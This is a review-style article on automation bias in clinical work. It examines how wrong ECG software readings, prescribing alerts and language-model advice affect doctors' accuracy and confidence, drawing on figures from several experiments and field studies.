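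Researchers can avoid comparing different sets of correct readings by asking the same people how confident they are before and after they see the machine's output. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* did this with software that recognises genetic syndromes from pictures of faces. Participants' average confidence rose by 0.296 after a correct prediction and fell by 0.056 after a wrong one. Among participants who also saw which areas of the face had influenced the software, it rose by 0.409 and fell by 0.154. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that correct output raises confidence more than wrong output lowers it.

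Confidence can also change while the diagnosis stays the same, as may have happened in Southern and Arnsten's experiment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents assessed mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI tool's output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. Confidence rose much more often than it fell. No group reassessed the mammograms without the tool, so some of the increase may have come from looking twice.

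### How closely confidence follows accuracy

The Brno ratings can't show calibration in the strict sense, because a rating of 8 out of 10 is not a claim to be right 80% of the time. Novotny and colleagues instead calculated a rank correlation, which measures how far the order of the readings by confidence agrees with their order by quality, from dangerously incorrect to correct. It is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Overconfident readers can still have a high rank correlation if they are least confident where they do worst, and their ratings would then still show which ECGs most needed a second look.

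When the fellows read unaided, their confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.21 in both groups). With a wrong diagnosis, the correlation fell to 0.12 for the cardiology fellows and 0.15 for the others. With a right diagnosis, it barely changed for the cardiology fellows (0.20) but fell to 0.12 for the others. A single printed diagnosis, whether right or wrong, therefore seems to have weakened the correlation for the less specialised fellows. One likely reason is that a right diagnosis let them give correct answers they were unsure about.

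Chance could account for some of these changes. Each group made 1,500 unaided readings and 750 with a wrong automated diagnosis. A rough test that treats every reading as independent gives p-values of about 0.04 for the fall among cardiology fellows and 0.17 for the others. The real uncertainty is greater, because each fellow contributed many readings.

Bond and colleagues reanalysed the ratings after rescaling them for each fellow, because some people tend to give higher ratings than others. The link between confidence and accuracy again weakened in both groups when the automated diagnosis was wrong. *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, a 2018 conference talk on the same data, reported that it fell from 0.256 to 0.198 for cardiology fellows and from 0.190 to 0.151 for the others.

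Wrong automated diagnoses also appeared to affect the confidence of the non-cardiology fellows more than that of the cardiology fellows, but Bond and colleagues found that this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). When fellows read the ECG correctly, the gap in confidence between right and wrong automated diagnoses was larger for the cardiology fellows. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which group's confidence a wrong diagnosis affects more.

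The talk also shows that the drops in accuracy Bond and colleagues published, 43.20 and 58.95, are percentage points. Cardiology fellows were right 84.86% of the time when the automated diagnosis was right and 41.66% when it was wrong. For the other fellows, the figures were 86.38% and 27.43%. These figures and the odds ratios imply that unaided accuracy was nearer 43% than 50%, but that a wrong diagnosis still lowered it by about 8 points.

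### Low confidence as a warning sign

A hospital might use confidence as a safety signal, for example by sending a cardiologist every ECG that the first reader felt unsure about. In Brno, the fellows' confidence did predict their accuracy to some extent. After adjustment for specialty, experience and the type of diagnosis shown, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct reading by 1.19, which amounts to about 4.8 from the bottom of the scale to the top. Seeing a correct printout instead of a wrong one multiplied the odds by more than twice that, so the fellows' confidence was a weaker predictor of accuracy than whether the printout was correct.

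Bond and colleagues tested how well decision trees could identify correct readings from features of the reader, including confidence, age, experience and specialty. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of simple questions, such as whether confidence exceeds a certain level. The best tree classified 64.67% of readings correctly. Someone who assumed that every reading was correct would have been right 58.11% of the time (the no-information rate), so the tree improved on that by only 6.56 percentage points.

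*Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms* describes an earlier model that used confidence alone and was right 62.78% of the time. Adding age, experience and specialty raised that only to 64.11%. The talk gives the confidence-only model a sensitivity of 42.76% and a specificity of 77.64%, which fit the talk's other figures if the model's task was to detect wrong readings. In that case, among 100 readings of which 42 were wrong, the model would flag 18 of the wrong ones and 13 of the 58 correct ones. The 24 wrong readings it missed would make up more than a third of the 69 it did not flag.

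High confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a second opinion, although low confidence is still a reason to get one. The model's results combine readings made with and without a printed diagnosis. Confidence followed accuracy less closely when that diagnosis was wrong, so it may be an even weaker guide than these results suggest in the cases where a hospital most needs one.

Low confidence also fails as a warning if unsure doctors don't ask for help. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, Avidan, Weizman and colleagues (2026) sent 40 Apple Watch recordings to 196 primary care physicians in Israel. Each recording came with the watch's diagnosis, which was wrong for half the recordings. The physicians could answer atrial fibrillation, normal rhythm, another rhythm, or that they did not know and would consult a colleague. Although 48% of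 the physicians reported low confidence, they rarely chose to consult on the recordings of normal rhythm. They identified 75.2% of these correctly and called 13.2% atrial fibrillation, which left less than 12% of answers for "another rhythm" and "would consult" combined.

Physicians who reported more confidence were no less likely to misread atrial fibrillation. The watch's diagnosis mattered much more, with the odds of a misreading 32.3 times as high when it was wrong as when it was right. As in the Brno study, comparing wrong diagnoses with right ones exaggerates the harm. Physicians seem to have rated their confidence in general, not for each answer, so the ratings can't show whether they felt less sure about the recordings they misread.

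### Wrong answers with persuasive explanations

The wrong diagnoses in Brno were labels without reasons, which a reader could compare with the tracing. Some AI tools also give reasons for their answers. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested the effect of wrong reasons on 111 medical students. The trial did not involve ECGs, but it compared confidence in right and wrong answers when all the AI's advice was misleading.

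The students had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main clinical rotations. According to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026), each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group of 37 students saw no explanations, another group saw correct AI-generated explanations, and the third saw misleading ones. The misleading explanations were similar to the correct ones in length and format, and often used true statements to support a false conclusion.

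Students' average confidence on a 3-point scale was 1.42 without explanations, 1.90 with correct ones and 1.92 with misleading ones. Misleading explanations raised confidence about as much as correct ones, and students were more confident even in the answers they got wrong. Students who saw correct explanations were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident either way, so their confidence was not a useful sign of whether they had made a mistake.

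The same explanations also made the students less accurate. Students answered 9% of questions correctly with misleading explanations, compared with 21% without explanations and 23% with correct ones. Of the wrong answers given with misleading explanations, 70% were the option the explanation supported, compared with 25% of the wrong answers given without explanations. These are about 64% and 20% of all answers in each group, so the misleading explanations increased choices of that option by roughly 44 percentage points.

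These students were more easily misled than the doctors in Brno, who were less confident with a wrong diagnosis than with a right one, presumably because some of them noticed that it did not fit the tracing. The students knew too little to check, since their score of 21% is about what guessing would achieve on questions with five options. A doctor may be in a similar position with an unfamiliar ECG pattern, but an experienced cardiologist seldom would be.

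The finding that confidence did not differ between right and wrong answers is also less precise than the finding that confidence rose overall. The misleading group gave only about 83 correct answers out of 925 (9%), so the trial could have missed a modest difference. Teng and colleagues also acknowledged that the trial might overstate the effect of real AI tools, whose output is often partly right, because every explanation in that group was completely wrong.

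## How often do wrong ECG diagnoses go uncorrected in practice?

Three studies traced software errors about atrial fibrillation into patients' records, and between 8% and 47% of them went uncorrected. The lowest rate comes from a hospital study that counted corrections generously, and the highest from general practitioners. Some patients took drugs they did not need, although serious complications were rare. Nobody knows how many of the uncorrected errors doctors would have made without the software's reading, because no doctor in these studies read the same tracings without it.

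Two of the studies took place in hospitals: *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) and *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012). The third is the Swedish primary care study by Lindow and colleagues.

| Study | Software errors followed up | Left uncorrected | Consequences for patients |
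|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | 382 patients with a false diagnosis | 92 (24%) | 39 treated inappropriately, 90 given unnecessary tests |
| Bae and colleagues | 217 ECGs with a false or missed diagnosis | 17 (8%) | Some inappropriate tests or treatment, no serious harm |
| Lindow and colleagues | 77 patients with a false diagnosis | 36 (47%) | 12 given unnecessary anticoagulants, no major bleeding found |

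### False diagnoses in hospital patients

Bogun and colleagues re-read 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients that the software had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%), and 382 patients (35%) had at least one wrong label. The share is higher for patients because many had several ECGs.

The physician who ordered the ECG failed to correct the error for 92 of the 382 patients (24%). Some later articles incorrectly give the study's figure as two thirds.

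As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs that alter the heart's rhythm. That is 10% of the patients whose ECGs the software misread, and 42% of those whose physician missed the mistake. Both percentages appear in the literature.

Another 43 patients received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal (intermittent) atrial fibrillation based on the misread ECGs. This diagnosis is hard to correct because doctors expect normal ECGs between episodes. A normal ECG the following month would cast doubt only on a diagnosis of constant atrial fibrillation.

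### False and missed diagnoses together

Bogun and colleagues, and later Lindow and colleagues, selected ECGs whose printouts mentioned atrial fibrillation, so neither group could find cases that the software had missed. Bae and colleagues started from 10,279 ECGs of all kinds, which two cardiologists re-read. Atrial fibrillation appeared on the tracing, the printout or both in 1,057 of them. The software correctly identified it on 840 ECGs, printed it on 98 that showed another rhythm, and missed it on 119. About 10% of its atrial fibrillation diagnoses were therefore false, and it missed about 12% of the true cases.

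The software was more likely to print a false diagnosis when the heart was beating slowly or electrical noise disturbed the recording. It was more likely to miss atrial fibrillation when the heart was beating fast or the atria's electrical activity was faint.

Of the 217 errors, 17 (7.8%) went uncorrected. Lindow and colleagues, however, quote a correction rate of 85% for this study, which would leave 15% uncorrected. They probably counted only the 98 false diagnoses, the kind of error they were studying. That rate would fit if 15 of the 17 uncorrected errors were false diagnoses and the other two were among the 119 missed cases. Even if all 17 were false diagnoses, 83% of false diagnoses would have been corrected, more than the 76% in Bogun's study.

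Bae and colleagues also counted an error as corrected if the machine printed the right diagnosis on a repeat ECG. A repeat can correct the diagnosis even when the doctor believed the first printout, so doctors may have missed more errors than the 7.8% that remained uncorrected in the hospital's care. Repeats may be especially good at revealing missed atrial fibrillation, because the software missed it most often when the heart was racing, and a recording made after the heart had slowed down would be easier for it to read.

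### General practitioners in Sweden

The Swedish study covered every ECG recorded over six months of 2016 in a region of about 200,000 people, where all 31 health centres stored their ECGs in one central database. Of 13,011 patients who had an ECG, 988 received an automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or flutter, and 89 of those diagnoses were wrong. The doctor's interpretation was on record for 77 of the 89 patients, and in 36 cases the doctor had accepted the software's wrong diagnosis.

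Only 3% of the misdiagnosed patients had come in with palpitations, while about half (49%) were at a scheduled visit for a condition such as high blood pressure or diabetes. For many of them, the printout must have been the first suggestion of a rhythm disorder, and their doctors had no report of palpitations to weigh it against.

Twelve patients started an anticoagulant because of the false diagnosis. Ten were also sent to an emergency department because of it, and five to a hospital outpatient clinic. Five were referred for an ultrasound scan of the heart, and one for cardioversion, a procedure to restore a normal heart rhythm, which this patient did not need. Lindow and colleagues excluded any treatment or referral for which the records gave another reason.

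The study found no major bleeding among the 12 patients on anticoagulants, but this is weak evidence that the drugs were safe for them. At the usual rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, 12 patients would be expected to have about 0.35 to 0.52 bleeds in a full year, so zero was the most likely number even if the drugs were as dangerous for these patients as for anyone else. Five of the 12 later received a correct diagnosis, either at a follow-up visit or from the regional service that supervises anticoagulant treatment.

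The 12 patients were about one in 1,100 of those who had an ECG. At the same rate, a region of this size would have about 24 such patients a year.

In nine cases the general practitioner asked a cardiologist to interpret the ECG, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time. If those nine are among the 41 corrections in the study, the general practitioners corrected 32 of the other 68 errors (47%) on their own. Cardiologists might not have caught all 77 errors, because a doctor who asks for help usually has a doubt already, and the cardiologist then reads the tracing knowing that something about it looked wrong. Wang, Seow and colleagues (2017), in *Rhythmic chaos*, report that cardiologists often receive referrals for atrial fibrillation that only the computer has diagnosed, and warn that some of these patients may have been taking anticoagulants needlessly.

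The Swedish doctors corrected 53% of the errors, and Bogun's hospital physicians corrected 76%. Hospital physicians may be better at reading ECGs, but the Swedish errors may also have been harder to spot. The Swedish software was wrong in 9% of its diagnoses, compared with 19% in Bogun's study. As a program improves, it probably stops making crude mistakes first, and the remaining mistakes may be on tracings that most doctors would also find difficult. Doctors can then correct a smaller share of the errors without trusting the program any more than before.

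### A missed diagnosis and a stroke

A doctor who accepts a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation usually creates a record of it, such as a prescription or a referral, but a missed case leaves little in the records until the patient has a stroke. *Computer often fails to diagnose atrial fibrillation in ventricular paced rhythm*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes an elderly man who arrived at hospital with a massive stroke. His pacemaker was making his ventricles beat at regular intervals, which hid the irregular rhythm that usually reveals atrial fibrillation. The software reported that the pacemaker was also driving his atria, but they were fibrillating, and the tracing showed none of the electrical spikes that atrial pacing would produce.

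He had two earlier ECGs. On one, the software made the same mistake and the reviewing physician signed the same diagnosis. On the other, both the software and the physician reported the paced ventricles and noted that interference made the tracing hard to interpret, but neither named an atrial rhythm. The man had therefore never been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, and the blog attributes his stroke to it.

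ECG software often makes errors on patients with pacemakers. In the NewYork-Presbyterian review, as quoted in the blog, physicians had to revise the rhythm diagnosis on 258 of 343 ECGs with pacemaker activity (75%). Most often, the software had not named the heart's underlying rhythm. These tracings are hard for people too, and according to the blog, the regular beat can mislead both the computer and the physician. The physician who signed the earlier ECG may have copied the printout, or seen a steady beat and looked no further.

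### When the older program was wrong

In *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm* (2019), Smith, Rapin and colleagues compared the first version of a neural network with Veritas, an older program, on 24,123 consecutive ECGs. The comparison between programs is now dated, but the study is still useful here because the physicians had seen Veritas's output when they over-read the ECGs, so their final readings show which of its mistakes they caught.

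Smith and colleagues took a random 500 of the 858 ECGs on which at least one of the two programs reported atrial fibrillation, and compared the readings with an expert interpretation. Veritas was right on 80.2%, the physicians who reviewed its readings on 90.0%, and the neural network on 91.2%. On the roughly 99 ECGs that Veritas got wrong, the physicians' final reading was right 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 52% to 71%) and the neural network 90% of the time.

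These percentages also give an estimate of how often physicians overruled Veritas when it was right. They corrected about 61 of its 99 mistakes and left the other 38. Since they had 50 wrong readings in all, the remaining 12 or so must have been ECGs that Veritas had read correctly. Physicians therefore overruled about 3% of its correct readings, and over-reading removed about five errors for each one it introduced.

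Smith, the lead author, goes further in *I was reading EKGs on the system and came across this one*, a post on the same blog, and takes the 62% to mean that the computer's output made the physicians' readings worse. The study can't establish that without the physicians' unaided accuracy on the same 99 ECGs. The neural network's 90% shows that the tracings contained enough information for a correct diagnosis, but not that these physicians would have found it by themselves. Without a printout, Tsai's residents were right on 57% of the ECGs that their software misread, so 62% could be an ordinary score on difficult tracings. It could also be well below what the more experienced physicians in a hospital would have scored unaided.

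Bogun, Bae and Lindow and their colleagues had no unaided readings to compare with either.

The case that prompted Smith's post is just as hard to interpret. The software had printed "sinus rhythm", the normal heart rhythm, on two ECGs from a woman admitted with sepsis. Smith judged that the first showed atrial flutter and the second probably atrial fibrillation, which a later recording confirmed. By the time Smith saw the second ECG, another physician had already signed it as sinus rhythm. Smith blames the printout. Ken Grauer, commenting below the post, agrees that the printout apparently influenced the physicians, but adds that the second tracing was not very irregular and had several bumps that almost looked like P waves. A physician could have mistaken it for sinus rhythm without seeing the printout.

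### What physicians' edits can show

Chiu and colleagues examined 159,630 reports that 104 physicians signed between 2011 and 2023, a far larger sample than in any of these studies. They counted 31.3% of the reports as changed, but they included any difference in wording, so rephrasing a sentence counted the same as removing a false diagnosis of a heart attack.

Chiu and colleagues tracked 69 common terms to see what physicians changed. In the 49,889 reports that physicians edited, they deleted "anterior infarct" (death of muscle at the front of the heart) from 44.6% of the reports that contained it, and "inferior infarct" (the same damage on the underside) from 32.0%. Physicians changed nothing in the other 109,741 reports, including any infarcts the software had printed, so the share of all "anterior infarct" statements that they deleted must be lower than 44.6%.

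No expert panel re-read the ECGs, so the only evidence of the software's accuracy is whether one physician deleted or kept its statements, which doesn't prove it right or wrong. That physician may have deleted a correct statement by mistake or because it seemed too vague to keep, or may have missed an error.

The edits also don't show that physicians reached their own view of the tracing, because all of them worked on a report the software had already written. A physician who deleted "anterior infarct" clearly questioned that statement, but may have kept the next line only because it was already there. Someone reading the tracing without the software's report might have written a different one.

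Chiu and colleagues found that physicians editing the software's readings deleted terms related to poor blood supply, including infarcts, 7,290 times and added them only 869 times. The software may report too many infarcts, or physicians may check the statements in front of them more closely than they search for problems the software has not reported, which would produce omission errors. However, physicians added terms for abnormal rhythms 6,589 times and deleted them 4,971 times. They evidently did look beyond the printout for rhythm problems, which is evidence against the second explanation as a general habit.

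Physicians also changed a smaller share of reports over time, from 42.2% in 2011 and 2012 to 18.4% in 2023, although the rate rose to 47.6% in between. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because newer versions of the software made fewer mistakes. Physicians could also have come to trust the software more, or a change of staff could have lowered the rate, since just eight physicians read more than half of the ECGs in the sample. Without correct diagnoses to compare the reports with, there is no way to distinguish these explanations.

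### Clinicians who say they ignore the printout

Many clinicians say they pay little attention to automated ECG diagnoses. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 British clinicians from emergency medicine, anaesthesia, critical care, cardiology, general practice and the first years of training. Most did not trust their ECG machines' readings. One called them "wildly inaccurate" and another "dangerous". Some had learned as students or junior doctors to disregard them, and a consultant in emergency medicine said this was probably the first thing anyone is taught about reading an ECG. A few did use the printout, mainly to compare it with what they had already found.

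This seems to conflict with the field studies, where doctors accepted a quarter or a half of the wrong diagnoses. The difference may be partly due to who was interviewed. Only three of the 23 clinicians were general practitioners, the group with the lowest correction rate in the field studies. The interviewers recruited through mailing lists and word of mouth, which tends to attract people with strong views. They were also developing their own ECG algorithm and showed the clinicians examples of its output, which may have encouraged complaints about existing machines.

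A doctor can also distrust the software and still accept some of its wrong diagnoses. Bogun's physicians corrected the software for three patients in four, and a doctor with that record could truthfully call it unreliable and describe themselves as sceptical. The errors they accepted would not change this impression, because they would not know those diagnoses were wrong.

One of the junior doctors described being affected by a printout despite having learned at medical school not to rely on automated readings. The machine had printed "STEMI", a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment, on an ECG they were reviewing. They searched the tracing and could not find it. "I was terrified," they told the interviewers. A doctor in that position might order more tests or call a cardiologist for a patient whose ECG they would have passed without hesitation if the machine had printed nothing.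 Chiu's method would record only whether the doctor edited the report.

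## What happens when prescribing software misses an error or raises a false alert?

Prescribers make more mistakes when software is wrong than when they work without it. In the main experiment on alerts, medical students prescribed a dangerous drug 29 percentage points more often when the software failed to warn about it, and withheld a safe drug 57 points more often when the software raised a false alert. In another experiment, general practitioners who had chosen the right treatment gave it up about a third of the time when the software recommended a wrong one. Newer AI tools can mislead clinicians in the same ways, although intensive-care doctors stopped most recommendations that were grossly unsafe.

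### Wrong recommendations

Goddard's experiment with 26 British general practitioners tested recommendations about what to prescribe rather than warnings about an order. The doctors worked online through 20 short cases, half of medium difficulty and half hard. In one, a 23-year-old man has had a painful elbow since a fall six weeks earlier. The skin is red and swollen, he has a mild fever, and fluid drawn from the swelling is full of white blood cells, a sign of infection. The right prescription was the antibiotic flucloxacillin with a suitable painkiller. The wrong answers were anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which would ease the pain but leave the infection untreated.

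For each case, the doctor typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it. The next page showed the software's advice. The doctor then typed a final prescription on a third page, where the advice was no longer visible. The advice was right in 14 of the 20 cases and wrong in the other six, which the program picked at random for each doctor.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% before the software's advice to 58.3% after it. They changed 68 of the 520 prescriptions (13.1%) from wrong to right and 27 (5.2%) from right to wrong. If they had followed the software's advice every time, they would have scored 70%.

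The doctors made harmful switches in 27 (17.3%) of the 156 cases with wrong advice, but a harmful switch was possible only when their first answer was right. If they were right at first in about half of those cases, as they were overall, they started with about 79 right answers and abandoned about 34% of them. By the same reasoning, right advice could have corrected about 181 wrong first answers, and the doctors corrected 38% of these. So they were hardly more willing to take good advice than bad. Goddard reached a similar conclusion with a different test. Of the 95 switches between right and wrong answers, 28.4% were harmful, close to the 30% expected if the doctors had ignored the quality of the advice, since 30% of it was wrong.

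All these counts depend on how Goddard marked the answers. Some doctors first named a drug without a dose. Goddard marked that first answer as right if the doctor then adopted a wrong dose from the advice, and as wrong if the doctor then added the correct dose. This rule counts some incomplete answers as helpful or harmful switches, so the software's influence may look larger than it was. The study also had no group of doctors who reconsidered their prescriptions without advice.

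### Who changed their prescriptions?

Doctors were more likely to change a prescription they felt unsure about. On a six-point scale, their average confidence was 3.76 in the first answers they later changed and 4.5 in those they kept. Doctors who said they trusted this particular software also changed more answers than those who didn't, but trust in decision support in general made no detectable difference. Goddard asked about trust in the software after the last case, so some doctors may have trusted it because they had agreed with its advice.

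Goddard's summary also lists case difficulty as an influence on switching. Doctors were less accurate and less confident in hard cases. They also changed somewhat more answers, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Harmful switches were not significantly more common in hard cases.

Doctors who had practised longer changed fewer answers (a rank correlation of −0.61). The less experienced half of the group also made more harmful switches, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The experiment could easily have missed a link between inexperience and automation bias, because there were only 27 harmful switches, made by 15 of the 26 doctors. Goddard had hoped to recruit more doctors and had planned to test time pressure as well, but a mailing to 3,005 general practitioners brought only 23 of them to the study's website.

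Doctors who doubted the software could still be influenced by it. Four called it unreliable in their closing comments, yet each had changed two to four prescriptions after seeing its advice, and at least one of them had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Missed and false alerts

Every case in Goddard's experiment came with a recommendation, so it couldn't show what happens when software fails to warn of a problem. Lyell and colleagues tested this with 120 medical students, who used a simulated prescribing system that gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts.

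The students first watched a short video that showed the alerts working correctly. The researchers told them to take as much care as they would with a real patient, to leave out any unsafe drug, and to believe the drug reference if it contradicted an alert. They described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told the students to always double-check them.

A simple scenario gave the student a brief patient history and a list of three medicines to prescribe, a task junior doctors do when admitting someone to hospital. One medicine was dangerous for this patient and the others were safe. When the alerts were right, a warning appeared after the student prescribed the dangerous drug. When they were wrong, it appeared after one of the safe drugs instead, and the dangerous one triggered no warning. A student who obeyed the wrong alert and checked no further would prescribe two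 drugs, the correct number, but one would be the dangerous drug.

In the scenarios without alerts, students knew that the system was not checking their orders, and the researchers advised them to use the drug reference to look for errors. Every student completed three scenarios of each kind. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

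| | No alerts | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts reduced omission errors by 40.8 percentage points. False alerts increased errors by 56.9 points, about twice the 28.7-point increase from missed alerts, partly because students had more correct decisions to lose. Without alerts, students prescribed the safe drug correctly 92.6% of the time but avoided only about half of the dangerous drugs. As a share of the decisions students got right without alerts in each case, the increase was 61% for false alerts and 56% for missed ones. When students would have decided correctly alone, the two kinds of failure therefore misled them about equally often.

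Lyell and colleagues also counted all the students' mistakes, including those unrelated to the alerts. The students made 320 errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts (58.8% fewer) and 597 with wrong alerts (86.6% more). These relative changes are not comparable with the percentage-point differences above. The 86.6% figure is also somewhat too high, because the analysis covered 356 scenarios with wrong alerts and only 324 without alerts. The increase per scenario was about 70%.

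Some students overrode correct alerts, explaining that the dose was the patient's usual one or naming the condition the drug was meant to treat. Neither reason shows that the drug was safe for the patient. Students who overrode false alerts often wrote that the drug reference gave no reason to avoid the drug. The researchers had asked students to check the reference for this.

### Interruptions and complexity

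Lyell and colleagues expected students to rely more on the software when the task was harder. They made some scenarios more complex by listing eight medicines instead of three and 17 relevant facts instead of six. In others, they interrupted students with a dose calculation that required finding and remembering three pieces of information.

Neither interruptions nor added complexity had a detectable effect on automation bias. When the alerts were wrong, students prescribed the dangerous drug in 79.2% of simple scenarios, 79.3% of interrupted ones and 75.0% of complex ones. They withheld the safe drug in 69.2%, 59.5% and 64.2% respectively.

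The researchers suggest that the interruptions did little harm because students had plenty of time to resume, and the half-finished orders still on the screen showed where they had stopped. Interruptions might do more harm on a busy ward. The interruption also appeared only while a student was viewing drug information, and the researchers excluded scenarios in which a student never triggered it, so the results provide little evidence about people who don't look anything up.

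The complex scenarios may not have been hard enough to test the idea. Without alerts, students missed 48.3% of the dangerous drugs in complex scenarios and 45.8% in simple ones, so the extra medicines and facts barely affected how well they found errors. But, also without alerts, they withheld the safe drug more often in complex scenarios (12.5%) than in simple ones (3.3%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). As a result, false alerts added about 52 percentage points to the error rate in complex scenarios and 66 in simple ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, although they did not test whether the two increases differed.

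The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because Lyell and colleagues chose the number of students to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more. Goddard's hard cases were a better test in one respect, because they did lower the doctors' unaided accuracy, but they produced too few harmful switches to be conclusive. Neither experiment shows that prescribers rely on software equally on easy and hard tasks.

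### How the design affects the results

In this experiment, whenever the software failed to warn about the dangerous drug, it also raised a false alert about a safe one. A student who removed the safe drug may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. Some of the 28.7-point increase in omission errors may therefore come from the false alert rather than the missing one. Comparing these results with scenarios in which the software gave no warning, but the student believed it was checking, would separate the two effects.

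Every scenario also contained exactly one planted error. Students didn't know this at the start, but anyone who noticed the pattern had a reason to stop after finding one problem, or after an alert seemed to have found it. That would exaggerate the harm from false alerts. But one in three or one in eight of the medicines on each list was dangerous, far more than most prescribers would expect. Prescribers who seldom see a dangerous order have less reason to search for one, so errors the software misses could do more harm in ordinary work than they did here.

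The instructions could also have affected the results in either direction. Telling students to double-check should have made them more careful, yet most still made the errors. But the researchers also told students that the alerts were highly accurate, although the alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios that included them. Students who believed this had some justification for relying on the software.

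The no-alert scenarios measure unaided accuracy well because students knew that finding errors was entirely up to them. They had the same drug reference in every scenario, and the researchers advised them to use it with or without alerts, so the difference between the conditions should mainly reflect the alerts. If students had wrongly believed that software was also checking their orders in the no-alert scenarios, the difference would have been smaller, because that belief is part of what makes a missed alert dangerous.

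The participants were students, which limits how far the results apply. Most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and just 5.8% had any training in electronic prescribing. Experienced prescribers would probably recognise more of the dangerous drugs and false alerts without help. The students may also have been less careful than they would be on a ward, because their mistakes could not harm real patients.

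### Language models that review prescriptions

Most prescribing alerts come from fixed rules. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead read a prescription or a patient's notes and explain in ordinary sentences what seems wrong. This can make their errors harder to classify, since a model can correctly report that a problem exists but misidentify it or recommend the wrong remedy. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a language model reviewed the medicines of 277 patients in north-west England. It flagged every patient who had a problem, but identified all the issues and the right responses in only 46.9% of patients.

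False alerts from a language model misled pharmacists less often than Lyell's alerts misled students. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, gave 213 prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital to two junior pharmacists. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other saw the model's warnings. The pharmacists identified 34 of the 62 faulty prescriptions alone and 61 with the model. The model also raised warnings about 15 prescriptions that experts had judged acceptable, and the pharmacists accepted five of those warnings. On a second review, the experts decided that three of the 15 prescriptions were faulty, and the pharmacists had accepted the warnings about all three. The pharmacists therefore accepted two of the 12 false alerts.

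The model warned about every faulty prescription, so the experiment couldn't measure omission errors. The results still suggest that missed alerts would have been dangerous. With the model, the pharmacists objected to 66 prescriptions, all of which it had warned about, and to none of the other 136. They also took about half as long per prescription as they did alone. This is consistent with looking closely only at prescriptions with a warning, which would have done no harm here because the rest were all acceptable. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may not examine unflagged orders carefully enough.

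Wrong suggestions may also explain a result in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Six pharmacists in Singapore searched complex cases for 91 planted drug problems. They identified 46% alone and 61% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. This difference could be due to chance. For wrong doses, however, their accuracy fell from 52% alone to 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues compare this with evidence that inaccurate AI predictions harm radiologists' performance. But the 43% includes both cases where the model was right about the dose and cases where it was wrong, and six pharmacists are too few to rule out chance.

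Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated right advice from wrong. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each, many about diagnosis or treatment. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing a language model's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong.

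In 48 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the model was wrong. The dermatologist gave up the right answer in 17 of these (35%), close to the estimate of 34% for Goddard's general practitioners. In six other cases, the dermatologist gave up the right answer even though the model was also right, so a switch from right to wrong doesn't always mean that someone followed wrong advice. The dermatologists were much better than the general practitioners at recognising good advice, which they adopted in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong and the model was right.

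The cited sources seem to have strongly influenced physicians. Those who thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 among those who saw no support. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been more likely to think its sources supported it. Even so, citations offer little protection against error if readers can mistake them for independent evidence, because the answer and the choice of sources came from the same model.

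Language models have also begun to advise on treatment in ordinary clinics. In the trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to the tool's red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters and partly in 57.3%. These percentages combine safe and unsafe advice, so they don't show how often clinicians followed the 42 outputs judged unsafe or inappropriate.

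### Advice on drugs and doses in hospital

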